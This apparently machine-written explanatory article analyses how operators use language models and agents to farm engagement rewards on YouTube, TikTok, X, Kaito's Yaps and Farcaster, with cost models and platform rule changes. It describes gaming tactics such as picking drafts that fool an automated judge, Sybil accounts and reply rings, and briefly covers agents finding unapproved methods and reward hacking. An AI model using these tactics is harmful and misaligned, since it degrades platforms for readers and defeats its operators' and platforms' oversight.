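# Language model agents that farm engagement rewards on platforms that pay for attention

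## How platforms pay for attention and how an automated account collects the money

Engagement farming is publishing posts, replies or videos mainly to collect the money that online platforms pay for attention. Engagement means the measured reactions to a post, such as views, likes, replies and reposts. Before language models existed, people farmed engagement with copied jokes and re-uploaded clips, but someone had to find or write each post, which limited how much one person could publish. A large language model (LLM), a program that produces fluent text on request, removes most of that work.

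The operator is the person or firm that sets up a farming account and receives its income. In an LLM-driven account, a model writes most of the posts and the operator publishes them with little or no review. Some operators hand the account to an autonomous agent, a model-based system that chooses its own actions over many steps, including when, where and what to post. AI researchers have reason to study these accounts because they are an early case of automated systems earning money under an incentive that anyone can measure and many can exploit.

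### Where the money comes from

A reward scheme is any arrangement that pays an account according to the attention or activity its posts receive. Some schemes share a platform's own income. YouTube pays the creator of an ordinary video 55% of the net revenue from the ads shown with it. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube allocates money from a common pool according to each creator's share of views, then pays the creator 45% of that allocation. It also sets aside 30% of net revenue from Premium subscriptions and 60% from Premium Lite, divides the money according to what subscribers watch, and applies the same 55% and 45% shares. More than 3 million creators belong to YouTube's revenue-sharing programme.

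Other schemes pay for each view that meets certain conditions. TikTok started a Creator Fund in 2020 and has since replaced it with higher-paying programmes for longer videos. One creator complained that his rate changed for no apparent reason. When Fortune (2023) asked how TikTok calculated the payments, a spokesperson said they depended on "average gross revenue and qualified views", which did not explain the changes. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) describes a version that covers only videos longer than a minute and takes into account originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement.

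X, formerly Twitter, counts impressions, each of which is one display of a post on a user's screen. Under X's Original Content Rewards Program, which began to replace an older revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026, an impression earns money only if the viewer subscribes to X Premium and at least half the post is visible in the main feed. Each viewer counts only once per post.

Crypto apps known as InfoFi (information finance) scored people's social media posts and rewarded them with points or tokens. A large following also brings in money without a reward scheme. Companies pay for sponsored posts, fans buy merchandise, and the operator can sell the account or a course on how to build one like it. This income doesn't require a platform's approval, so an account that fails every eligibility test may still earn something.

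### Views as a stand-in for worth

A platform would presumably like to pay for posts that keep people coming back and that advertisers are content to appear beside. It cannot read and judge every post, so it pays for a proxy, a stand-in that a computer can count. Views are a sensible proxy, up to a point, because people tend to watch more of what they like and each view gives the platform a place to put an advertisement. Economists often take this connection for granted. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform on which creators earn in proportion to engagement, engagement rises with quality, and generative AI cuts the cost of production. An operator farms engagement by finding a way to raise it without raising quality.

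The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for control. In the popular wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, follows an earlier classification by Manheim and Garrabrant in describing four mechanisms behind the law, all of which apply to view counts.

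In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the most-viewed posts are on average less good than their view counts suggest, because some of them were lucky. In the extremal form, the relation holds over the ordinary range but fails at the far end. A post with 5,000 views may well be better than one with 500, but a post that someone has tuned to reach 50 million may be a different kind of thing. In the causal form, good posts draw views but extra views don't make a post better, so an operator who finds a better hour to publish raises the view count without improving the post. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the adversarial form, in which adversaries set out to game a proxy that somebody else has chosen. Farming belongs here, although a farmer will also exploit the other three forms where possible.

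*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses mathematically how much damage to expect from optimising a measured score. A post's score can be written as M = G + D, where G is its true worth and D is the discrepancy between score and worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that what happens to the correlation between G and M as M is pushed higher depends on the tail of D, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are rare enough, a post with an enormous score probably owes a good part of it to worth. If D has a long tail, the top of the ranking fills up with posts whose discrepancy is huge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

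View counts look like a bad case. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), working for the European research group AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted mostly AI-generated material. The most-viewed account gathered 98 million views in a month with videos that the researchers categorized as "other AI slop", sports and animals. If posts of little worth can occasionally draw tens of millions of views, then D has a long tail. This inference is weakest in its judgment of worth, since people watched those videos and may have enjoyed them. But a payer that wanted original work did not get it if the video was the four-hundredth variation on one prompt.

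### The life of a farming account

The operator begins by opening an account, and most platforms require a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Vendors sell access to such numbers, and according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification is about $0.10 on X and $0.11 on TikTok. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Software can also handle the registration. In a test, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga built a program that opened accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube without a person at the keyboard (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts at once.

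An account in this state is worth almost nothing because it cannot yet get paid, and the ten-cent phone number is a trivial part of the cost of making it eligible. To join the scheme on X, the operator must buy a Premium subscription, pass an identity check, and have at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 impressions from verified users over the previous 90 days.

Next come the posts. Model providers charge by the token, which in this setting has nothing to do with crypto: DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines it as the smallest unit of text the model recognises, such as a word or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, costs $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output at off-peak hours, by the figures of Yotta Labs (2026). Suppose the operator sends instructions of 500 tokens and gets back a post of 60, with the model's longer reasoning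 mode switched off. The input costs $0.000075 and the output $0.000036, so the post costs about a hundredth of a cent. (Generated video costs far more.)

X charges $0.015 for each post that a program submits through its API, the interface that lets software use the platform directly. That is more than a hundred times the cost of generating the text. Reading the results costs less, at $0.001 for each of an account's own posts that its software retrieves. TikTok gives members of its programme a dashboard showing each video's qualified views and revenue per thousand views. Honest creators had wanted this kind of information, but farmers also need it to learn which posts to make again.

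Most of the content Stanusch and colleagues saw on the ten most-viewed accounts came from the same prompt or a slightly edited one. They describe accounts that post in bulk to test what the recommendation algorithm and the audience respond to, and that switch themes when a new trend appears. Accounts active during the month averaged about one post a day, and the busiest posted 374 times. Posting more was only weakly correlated with views (0.20), and none of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed. It was more strongly correlated with new followers (0.57), which matters because eligibility rules require followers. Each post can fairly be described as a gamble, with the few that succeed paying for the rest.

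Most accounts don't qualify for payment. TikTok requires 10,000 followers and 100,000 views within 30 days. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and only 62 of the 89 had made at least one video longer than a minute. About 13% of the videos qualified for direct payment. YouTube tells prospective members that they need 1,000 subscribers plus either 4,000 hours of public watch time in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. From February 2027, newcomers will need 8,000 hours or 20 million views.

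X pays qualifying operators every two weeks, provided the account has earned at least $30. Operators who don't qualify look for money elsewhere. Stanusch and colleagues found 12 accounts that carried advertisements or sponsored posts and 38 whose profiles pointed to AI tools or paid courses, often on making viral AI videos. But engagement fell steeply for two accounts that had built up an audience and then began to promote health supplements.

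Finally the account disappears, and the operator starts another. Over the 31 days, 32 of the 354 accounts vanished or changed their names, or about 0.3% a day. The researchers could not tell how many TikTok had removed and how many their owners had deleted. One account, which specialised in fake news footage, collected 85 million views before it went offline in October 2025, and its operator was already running two more. Another came back under a new name and reuploaded its old videos. The researchers found the accounts through a TikTok feed that they had trained to show AI content. That feed was more likely to show accounts that were doing well, so the sample is not random, and the ordinary farmer probably does worse than these figures suggest.

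### Who is after the money

An AI account can farm engagement without the AI wanting engagement. Whether the AI wants it in any sense depends on how much of the work the operator has handed over to it.

At the lowest degree of automation, a person uses a model to write posts. The person picks the subject, asks for ten versions, posts the best one and checks its engagement numbers the next morning. Only the person is seeking the reward, because the model would return much the same text if no platform paid for posts.

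At the next degree, a script does the posting. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built such a system to see whether they could. They kept a list of prompts in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text, another service made pictures of a consistent invented character, and commercial scheduling software published the results and logged them. Once set up, the system needed no human input. Only the operator still has an interest in the money. A script may improve over time if its author has added a rule such as "use the prompts that got the most views last week more often". The system as a whole then optimises for engagement because of that rule, while the model still answers prompts one at a time.

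An autonomous agent, by contrast, chooses its own methods. The operator gives it a goal, such as growing the account or earning as much as possible, along with access to the platform and the figures. Platforms now support such agents. X's developer pages, for example, offer resources for AI agents, including a file of instructions and servers through which a model can operate outside software. The agent still pursues income because of the operator, who receives it. But it selects its actions by their expected effect on engagement, and it may find methods that the operator never thought of and would not have approved.

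The cases differ in how they respond when the platform changes what it pays for, for instance from views to replies. The person with the chatbot notices and asks for different posts. The simple script carries on as before until its author edits the prompts. The agent, if it can see its earnings, adjusts its posts on its own, and it doesn't need to value money to do so. Separately, feedback from engagement may alter the model itself, so that it learns to score well on a proxy in ways that defeat the proxy's purpose. Researchers call that reward hacking, and the term concerns the model's training or behaviour, regardless of who receives the money.

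Stanusch and colleagues call the accounts in their study "Agentic AI Accounts", but they define them as accounts that use generative tools to automate production, and elsewhere call them semi-automated. They inferred the automation from regular posting and near-identical content. Most of these accounts could just as well be run by a person with a subscription to a video generator, and nothing in the study shows that an agent runs any of them.

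The rules also blur these distinctions. X refuses to pay for content that "was created or posted using automated means". This clearly covers scripts and agents, but it may not cover a person who asks a model for a draft and pastes it in by hand. X would also find that case very hard to detect from the outside.

### When farming pays

Four quantities decide whether an account is worth opening. Let r be its income per day, c its running cost per day, s the cost of setting it up, and h the chance on any given day that the platform removes it. If h stays the same from day to day, the account lasts 1/h days on average. It makes r − c on each of those days, and the operator pays s once. So

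expected lifetime profit = (r − c)/h − s.

Suppose r = $0.50, c = $0.05, s = $5 and h = 0.02. The account clears $0.45 a day and lasts 50 days on average, so it brings in $22.50, or $17.50 after the $5 set-up cost. Profit falls to zero when (r − c)/h = s, which happens at h = 0.45/5 = 0.09. At that rate the average account lasts about 11 days.

Real removal rates vary widely. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes, comments and followers, then checked five weeks later whether the accounts that delivered them had been removed. X had removed 82% of the accounts, or about 4.8% a day, and TikTok had removed 4%, or about 0.1% a day. Those accounts sold engagement and did not collect rewards, so their removal rates are only a rough guide to how long a farming account would last. The table uses some of these rates in the formula and keeps the invented values of r, c and s.

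| Daily chance of removal (h) | Where the rate comes from | Average life | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | TikTok accounts lost or renamed, Stanusch and colleagues | 333 days | $145.00 |
| 0.02 | Invented example | 50 days | $17.50 |
| 0.048 | Accounts selling engagement on X, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 21 days | $4.38 |
| 0.09 | Break-even point | 11 days | $0.00 |

The formula overstates the farmer's profit because it assumes that money arrives from the first day. At $0.50 a day, an account on X would need 60 days to earn the $30 minimum payout, even if it qualified immediately and X carried unpaid balances forward. With h = 0.02, only about 30% of accounts survive that long. If an account earns nothing during a qualifying period of T days, the income term shrinks from r/h to (1 − h)^T × r/h, while the costs stay the same. A 30-day wait cuts the profit in the example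 from $17.50 to about $6, and a 90-day wait turns it into a loss of more than $3.

Cheap text lowers c, the account's daily cost. If a person needs 20 minutes a day to write three posts and values that time at $3 an hour, c is $1.00 and the account loses $0.50 a day, so it can't make a profit at any removal rate. If a model writes the posts instead, at the prices given earlier, the text costs a thirtieth of a cent, publishing through X's API costs 4.5 cents and reading the figures back costs 0.3 cents. That brings c to about $0.05, before the Premium subscription that X's scheme requires, and makes the account profitable. Further price cuts would matter little, because even if c fell to zero, the profit in the example would rise only from $17.50 to $20.

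Automation has a larger effect on the number of accounts one operator can run. Somebody who writes for 20 minutes per account can keep up 24 accounts in an eight-hour day, but a script doesn't have this limit. An operator who keeps N accounts running, and replaces each one that disappears, makes N × (r − c − hs) a day. With the invented figures and 100 accounts, that is $35 a day, and the operator would need to create two new accounts every day. Accounts that one operator passes off as separate people are called Sybil accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, though it does not describe them as collecting payments.

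Multiplying by N works only while the accounts stay independent. If a hundred accounts share a prompt, a posting schedule or a bank account, the platform has a hundred chances to notice the pattern, and one discovery can lead it to remove them all, so h is likely to rise with N. Identity checks limit N more directly, because each payee needs an identity that passes them. Income per account may also fall. Where a platform divides a fixed pool by share of views, as YouTube does with its subscription money, each farmed view slightly reduces what every other member of the scheme earns, including other farmers.

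## Crypto apps that paid people to post

The InfoFi apps had no social network of their own and paid for posts on X, so X's users had to read whatever the apps chose to reward. The crypto company Kaito opened one of the largest, Yaps, in December 2024 and closed it in January 2026, when X cut off Kaito's access to posts.

### How an account earned Yaps

Yu Hu, a former analyst at Deutsche Bank and Citadel, started Kaito in 2022 as a search engine for crypto investors. According to OAK Research's *Kaito (KAITO)* (2025), a subscription cost $833 a month. Subscribers could see, among other things, each project's "mindshare", its share of the attention in crypto discussions. Every day, Kaito distributed points called Yaps to people whose posts on X added to this attention.

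Participants connected an X account once to prove they owned it, then posted as usual. Kaito read the posts through X's API, scored them automatically and ranked the authors on public leaderboards. Individual crypto projects had leaderboards too. Lumiterra opened one in June 2025 and told participants that their Yaps score would determine their rank. The campaign was to run until Lumiterra issued its token.

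The money came later through airdrops, which are free distributions of tokens to chosen crypto wallets. Berachain and Story Protocol, two crypto projects, set aside part of their airdrops for people with Yaps. In its own airdrop in February 2025, Kaito gave 10% of all KAITO tokens to holders of Yaps and of its digital collectibles. According to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026), the token's fully diluted valuation (its price times the total number of planned tokens) peaked near $2 billion soon afterwards. At that peak, the airdropped tokens were worth about $200 million on paper. Nobody could know in advance what a Yap would be worth, but sums like this gave people a reason to collect as many as they could.

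Kaito never published its formula. Coinone, a Korean crypto exchange, gives the fullest description in its information sheet *카이토(KAITO)* (2025), which refers to Kaito as "we". The sheet lists three tests. "Proof-of-Work" measures how much relevant content an author produces. "Proof-of-Exchange" measures real interactions with other accounts and weights them by reputation. "Proof-of-Insight" assesses whether discussion is insightful, original and focused. According to the sheet, Kaito wanted something better than likes and impressions because bots can inflate them and they don't reflect real influence.

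Lumiterra told disappointed participants that a post could earn nothing if its engagement from eligible accounts fell below a threshold, or if Kaito's "LLM-based evaluation system" did not rate it as insightful or original enough. BitPinas' *Crypto’s New Money Printer?* also describes a language model that judged the quality of posts and could exclude spam. Rewards also depended on the author's reputation, which Kaito based on "Smart Followers", its name for accounts that its algorithm recognised as reputable in crypto, so an author with hundreds of thousands of ordinary followers could earn very little.

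These descriptions show that Kaito used a language model to decide whom to reward, but the evidence that people used language models to collect the rewards is much less complete.

### Writing for an automated judge

An author who writes for an automated judge has an advantage over one who writes for readers, even if the judge is fairly good. As before, a post's score M is its worth G plus a discrepancy D. Suppose a knowledgeable person writes one post with a worth 1 point above average and a discrepancy of zero, so its score is 1.

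A farmer asks a model for ten drafts on the same subject and publishes the one that the judge is likely to score highest. The drafts draw on the same few facts, so their worth, G, varies little, with an assumed average of 0 and standard deviation of 0.2. Their wording, structure and confidence of tone vary more, so D has an assumed average of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If G and D are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.02. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the farmer's post scores about 1.57 and outranks the expert's.

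Very little of that score reflects worth. G accounts for 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the gain, so the winning draft is only 0.06 points better than average. Readers would be much better off with the post that lost. At the token prices given earlier, the ten drafts cost about a tenth of a cent.

The calculation assumes that the farmer can predict the judge's scores perfectly, which overstates how well the farmer would do. Kaito's secrecy made the scores harder to predict, but authors could learn from its feedback. According to Coinone's information sheet, points were updated in real time as authors posted, and the daily count gave them far more accurate feedback than likes or comments. An author with several accounts could try several styles and keep the one that earned the most.

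A farmer may not need to experiment if model judges already favour model-written text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model rate stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, without telling either who had written them. The people found the human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with AI ahead on authenticity and elaboration. The model strongly favoured the AI stories and gave them all perfect scores on several dimensions, including originality and value.

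The farmer might not even need to use the same model as the judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined the results of an earlier study in which various models chose between texts by various authors. It found that the models shared a preference for model-written text and had no detectable extra preference for their own.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), by contrast, tested a model that judged search results and found no strong bias towards AI-assisted versions of human-written documents over the originals. The task may explain the difference. Rewording a document doesn't much change whether it answers a search query, while a model judging originality has less definite criteria and may rely more on style. Kaito wanted both relevance and originality, so its judge may or may not have favoured AI-assisted posts. None of these experiments used crypto posts.

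Good marks for the text were not enough, because Kaito also required engagement from reputable accounts. OAK Research reported in March 2025 that some users were posting replies written with ChatGPT under the tweets of Smart Followers. Replies there are more likely to draw a reaction from an account whose reactions count.

### What people saw on X

OAK Research's report makes the most specific claim that Yaps farmers used a language model, but it doesn't estimate how many did. It also describes a creator who posted provocative opinions he didn't hold in order to climb the leaderboard, a tactic that doesn't require AI.

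Other complaints concern volume. *Kaito Adjusts Crypto Mindshare Algorithm After Backlash* (Okoth, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a critic who worked at the crypto research firm Redacted Research described a man who "drops 900+ replies in a day". Over 16 waking hours, that is a reply every 64 seconds. It's hard to believe anyone would do this without software, but the software could have posted stock phrases from a list.

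YAPE.CLUB organised a campaign for a project called Maneki. Its *AI Weapon of Mass Attention* says that the campaign produced around 40,000 tweets but brought in few real users. Most of the tweets were low-effort, recycled material, yet they still appeared on Kaito's leaderboards. Apart from introducing a new product, the organisers had no obvious reason to criticise their own work, so their account is fairly good evidence that Kaito's scoring let poor posts through. It is not evidence that a model wrote the posts, since people can also recycle tweets by hand.

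High scores did not mean lasting interest in a project either. Okoth reports that the mindshare of Loud, an InfoFi experiment, rose to 60%. The fully diluted valuation of its token peaked at $30 million and fell to $1.4 million within two weeks.

Kaito changed its rules several times in response. In June 2025 it said it would stop counting posts that were only about rewards or rankings, and would limit how many of an author's posts could count each week. In July Hu conceded that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming" (blocmates, *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content*, 2025). Hu attributed this partly to AI tools and partly to X's own payments to creators. Kaito then required a minimum reputation to enter the leaderboards.

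A reputation threshold, like a qualifying period, delays a farmer's income, but it also hurts honest newcomers. After a further update in August, one user called the changes "a disaster for small accounts", according to blocmates' *"KaitoFail?" New Rules Ignite War Between Big and Small Creator Accounts* (2025). The threshold also does little about an established account whose owner starts letting a model write the replies.

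ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto fraud, became one of the best-known critics of these apps. Late in 2025 he complained that even donation threads for open-source developers were filling up with "AI garbage content". MEXC's *InfoFi projects under attack for rewarding AI slop social media content* quotes his offer of $5,000 to the first person to collect the user lists of Kaito Yaps, Wallchain, Galxe, Layer 3, Cookie and Xeet. He soon replaced the offer with a separate bounty for each platform and said the list for Xeet, with 144,000 X accounts, was already complete.

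That number is a count of participants, an unknown share of whom were ordinary people. A researcher could use a list like this to check how often the accounts post and how similar their posts are, but ZachXBT based his complaints on what he saw in his feed. According to MEXC, he had already written in July that InfoFi had only served to "boost AI slop and low-quality content". He also accused Billions Network, one of Kaito's partners, of inflating its user numbers, though BeInCrypto's *ZachXBT Accuses Kaito of Heavily Inflating User Metrics* notes that he offered no proof of fraud.

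Two of the platforms on his list, Galxe and Layer 3, are better known for blockchain quests, in which a project rewards people for completing set tasks such as following an account or trying an app. The platform mostly checks that somebody did the task and doesn't grade writing, so an operator with a script and a hundred wallets can farm quests without a language model. Models become useful when a task calls for an original post or comment.

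The largest figure in the dispute came from Ki Young Ju, founder of the crypto data firm CryptoQuant. On 10 January 2026 he wrote on X, "Bots generated 7,754,367 posts yesterday, up 1,224%." The text of his post gives no method for telling bots from people. Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant Founder Calls Out X for Targeting Crypto Content Over Bots* (2026) describes the same total as posts containing crypto keywords. If that is right, the total includes posts by people as well as bots, and Ju attributed all of them to bots.

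The percentage implies a starting level of about 586,000 posts, so the volume rose about thirteenfold. Automation is a reasonable guess, since people don't usually start posting that much more about a subject overnight. But Yaps had been running for over a year by then, and a steady reward doesn't explain a sudden jump. Scams or a single large spam network might also explain it. Ju was complaining that X had responded to the bots by hiding genuine posts about crypto, and he did not blame InfoFi.

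### X ends the scheme

On 15 January 2026, X changed its developer rules to ban apps that reward users for posting, and revoked those apps' access to its API. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that such apps, known as InfoFi, had led to a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". He expected people's feeds to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

Without the API, InfoFi apps could no longer read and score posts in bulk, so they had no basis for paying anyone, human or bot. X therefore did not have to identify farming accounts to stop the payments. Kaito announced the same day that it would close Yaps and its paid leaderboards. Its token fell 14.5%, to about $0.59. Cookie, a competitor, shut down Snaps, its creator campaign system, according to TodayOnChain's *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*. Unchained (2026) reported that Xeet stopped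 all its campaigns.

Bier's statement deserves more weight than a user's complaint because X has data that outsiders don't, such as which accounts post through software and how often they submit the same text. But he gave no figures, and people call any bland post "AI slop," so his remark doesn't establish how much of the spam came from language models.

InfoFi's defenders had a reasonable case. According to Coinone's sheet, before leaderboards, companies that wanted publicity had to choose influencers on a middleman's recommendation and pay them in advance. Kaito offered to pay for measured results and let anyone compete. Its public rankings also showed clearly who was posting as part of a campaign. OAK Research agreed that Yaps had helped many smaller creators gain recognition and earn money, although its article ends with a referral link to Kaito.

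The rankings could also pick out people with real expertise. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* reports that Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum blockchain, held first place for a time, though a score weighted by reputation would favour someone that famous whatever he wrote.

Hu defended Kaito, writing that over the previous year it had tried tighter eligibility, higher thresholds, filters based on social and blockchain data, and different incentives. But X kept changing its algorithm, he wrote, and rival InfoFi projects launched with looser thresholds or none, so "issues of low quality and spam largely remained across the broader crypto space".

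Hu's point about the rivals was reasonable. All these apps paid for posts in the same feed, so if a strict app turned a farmer away, its users would still see the posts that other apps paid the farmer to write. This is a reason to have one rule for every app, which only X could impose. Hu wrote that people now agreed that "a permissionless distribution model", which anyone can join without approval, "is no longer viable", and he did not ask for Yaps to continue. Kaito replaced it with Kaito Studio, which works with selected creators and is closer to a conventional marketing agency.

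Bier's prediction is hard to test. A fair test would compare accounts that had taken part in InfoFi with similar accounts that had not, before and after 15 January. The total amount of spam is a poor measure because people can also make money from spam without InfoFi. Search Engine Journal reported that Bier described a separate wave of chatbot spam, most of it "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence", whose operators wanted to build up accounts and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies.

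### Token rewards on Steemit and Farcaster

Platforms were paying users in tokens for posts before machine-written text became cheap. Steemit, a social network launched in 2016, rewarded users with its own token. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that users colluded to exploit the rewards, bots manipulated the system, and the money ended up with a small number of accounts. Activity also rose and fell with the token's price.

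Much of this happened before language models could produce a plausible post for a hundredth of a cent. Colluding users can reward one another whatever their posts say, so a shortage of good text never hindered them much.

Yang and colleagues studied Farcaster, a network similar to X that opened to the public in 2023. Any developer can create a token and reward Farcaster users with it. Posts, likes and follows are public, and so are the token payments on the blockchain, so the researchers could connect what an account received with what it did next. Their data run to 27 April 2025 and cover 574,829 accounts with linked wallets, about 165 million posts and replies, and about 88 million token transactions.

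The study covered tips between users and three rewards distributed by a formula or algorithm. DEGEN rewards depended on nominations, which users made by replying to a post they liked with a message such as "100 $DEGEN". MOXIE used an open formula that counted an account's posts, replies and staked (locked-up) tokens. Farcaster itself paid weekly rewards of $1 to $300 in USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and kept its scoring secret.

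To estimate what a reward did, the researchers paired each recipient with a similar account that had not received it. They matched the accounts on age, posting, following and other activity. Then they compared how the two groups changed between the four weeks before the first reward and the four weeks after it. If recipients went from 3 posts a week to 5 while the matched accounts went from 3 to 4, the estimated effect would be one post. (These numbers are invented.)

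This method works only if the two groups followed parallel trends before the reward. The submitted version of *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* tests this for 81 combinations of a reward and an activity, counting linking a wallet as a reward. Of these, 63 passed, 6 passed with a deviation in one week, and 12 failed. The table gives that version's results for the three algorithmic rewards. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality among recipients, from 0 if all receive the same amount to 1 if one account receives everything.

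| Reward | Basis | Posts written | Likes received | Reposts received | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN | Nominations by users | Rose | No clear effect | Fell | 0.84 |
| MOXIE | Open formula | Rose, but failed the check | No clear effect, and failed the check | Fell | 0.92 |
| USDC | Secret score | No clear effect | Rose | Fell | 0.86 |

The researchers treat likes and reposts as measures of quality and conclude that token rewards tend to increase the amount of content but not its quality. They suggest that USDC rewards encouraged posts that get a quick like but that few people think are worth reposting. Reposts fell for all three rewards, so the decline doesn't depend on the poor design of one token.

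The fall in reposts depends on a statistical choice. At first the analysis showed that rewards increased most kinds of activity. The researchers then adjusted for everything else an account did and received, including after the reward. That removes some of the reward's own effects, because a reward that makes people post more will also bring them more reactions. The adjusted result is best understood as showing that, among accounts with similar overall activity, those that had received a reward got fewer reposts. It doesn't show that their total reposts went down.

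A further analysis asked whether accounts that received rewards more often also changed more. It estimated

ΔY = α + β log(R) + γC + ε,

where ΔY is the change in an activity, R is the number of rewards, C stands for the account's earlier behaviour and ε is the error. For DEGEN and posting, β is 12.7, which the submitted version reads as about 13 extra posts a week for each reward. The equation doesn't support that reading, because R enters as a logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of rewards goes with 12.7 × 0.693, or about 9, extra posts a week. For USDC, doubling goes with about 51 more likes received and 21 fewer reposts. Even these figures may partly run backwards, since an account that posts more has more chances to earn a reward.

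The size of the payments may explain some of the differences between tokens. The median recipient of DEGEN's algorithmic reward got tokens worth $111, while the median recipient of USDC got $1. Plausibly, only the larger sum persuaded people to post more. The study compares how often people received rewards, but not how much the rewards were worth.

The study's evidence of farming is indirect. Farcaster's co-founder and the developers of DEGEN and MOXIE reported farming. In an average week, only 7.6% of MOXIE's recipients were new, compared with 48% of USDC's, and the researchers suspect that experienced users had learned to exploit MOXIE's open formula. They may be right, but the formula also favoured people who already held tokens, which would keep newcomers out even if nobody farmed. Kaito found that keeping a formula secret does not guarantee protection from farming either.

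The study found bots among the accounts giving money away. Two automated accounts sent 92.4% of all tips in a token called HIGHER, in trivial amounts, for actions such as replying to a post or entering a lottery. Sending a fixed tip takes a few lines of code and no language model. The researchers counted posts and reactions by the users who collected rewards, but did not try to determine whether a person or a model had written them.

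## Automated replies on X and the rewriting of its payment rules

While the InfoFi apps paid people to post on X, X also paid them through its own scheme, Creator Revenue Sharing, which ran from 2023 until 7 September 2026. Replies earned money for most of that time, but X stopped paying for them on 16 January 2026, the day after it banned the InfoFi apps. Over the rest of the year, it rewrote its rules on which posts earn money and what software may post.

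### Why a reply was worth money

In February 2023 Elon Musk promised that Twitter (now X) would share revenue from ads in reply threads with its paying subscribers. TechSpot reported that creators in 115 countries could earn money once the program launched. To join, an account needed a subscription and 15 million impressions in three months, according to YugaTech's *X (formerly Twitter) launches ads revenue sharing program for creators*. The money came from ads in the replies to the account's posts, so a post earned nothing if nobody opened its replies.

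In October 2023, after some creators complained that they were earning less than they expected, X engineer Eric Farraro explained that an ad counted toward their earnings only if a paying subscriber saw it, and that some posts hadn't drawn many replies, as techyes' *X twitter ad sharing revenue premium accounts* (2023) reports. His explanation also told engagement farmers to aim for long threads full of subscribers.

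From 8 November 2024, X based payments on how much Premium subscribers engaged with an account's posts, rather than on ads. X promised to count only "genuine interactions", according to techyes' *X pay premium users engage with each other* (2024). But one subscriber could now raise another's income just by replying, and a group of subscribers could agree to do this for one another.

Suppose 50 subscribers form such a group and each posts four times a day. To reply to everything the others post, a member has to write 49 × 4 = 196 replies a day. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 65 minutes of tedious work for a small sum. A language model can write all 196 for about two cents at the token prices given earlier. The group produces 9,800 replies a day, and other users see them whenever they open one of the threads.

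Replying to strangers could also earn money. X places Premium subscribers' replies higher in a thread, so a farmer who subscribed got a better position under popular posts. People who saw the replies might follow the account, and the impressions could help it qualify for payments. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, which gives the scheme's final rules, requires 5 million organic impressions in three months and doesn't exclude those on replies.

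### X stops paying for replies

The change of 16 January based payouts on "Verified Home Timeline impressions", which X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) describes as views of a post by Premium users in their main feed. Bier said that about half of reply spam had come from people who gamed revenue sharing through groups on the messaging app Telegram. According to PPC Land (2026), he wrote that X would now reward only "bangers that make it to Timeline".

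| From | What X paid for | How a reply could add to a post's income |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ads that subscribers saw among the replies | It made the thread longer and drew readers to the ads |
| November 2024 | Premium subscribers' engagement | It counted as engagement if a subscriber wrote it |
| January 2026 | Premium subscribers' views in the main feed | It might help the post reach more feeds |

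Bier's estimate is the best available evidence that X's own payments caused much of the spam, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in X's scheme. He didn't say how he reached it, or how many members of the Telegram groups used a language model. The estimate attributes half of the spam to the payments, so changing the payment formula could remove at most that half.

Nobody outside X can easily tell how much reply spam the change to its payment rules removed. The InfoFi ban came one day earlier and also took money away from people who wrote replies in bulk, so either change could explain a fall in reply spam in late January. X could separate the two effects by comparing accounts that belonged only to its own scheme with accounts that belonged only to an InfoFi app, but it has not published such a comparison.

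X also more than doubled the pool of money and said it might give more weight to Articles, its format for long posts, because some formats "require more effort". It offered $1 million for the top Article of the next payout period. Entries had to be at least 1,000 words long, and X would judge them mainly on the same verified impressions. Length is no longer a fair sign of effort, because a model can write 1,000 words for less than a tenth of a cent at the token prices given earlier. In June, X began letting developers draft and publish Articles through its API.

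### X restricts replies that software posts

X's next change applied to software, whether or not the account earned money. Since 23 February 2026, a program can reply to a post through the API only if the post's author has "summoned" the program's account by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts. In *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, X lists the change among its measures against LLM-generated spam and says it also restricted mentions and quotes by software.

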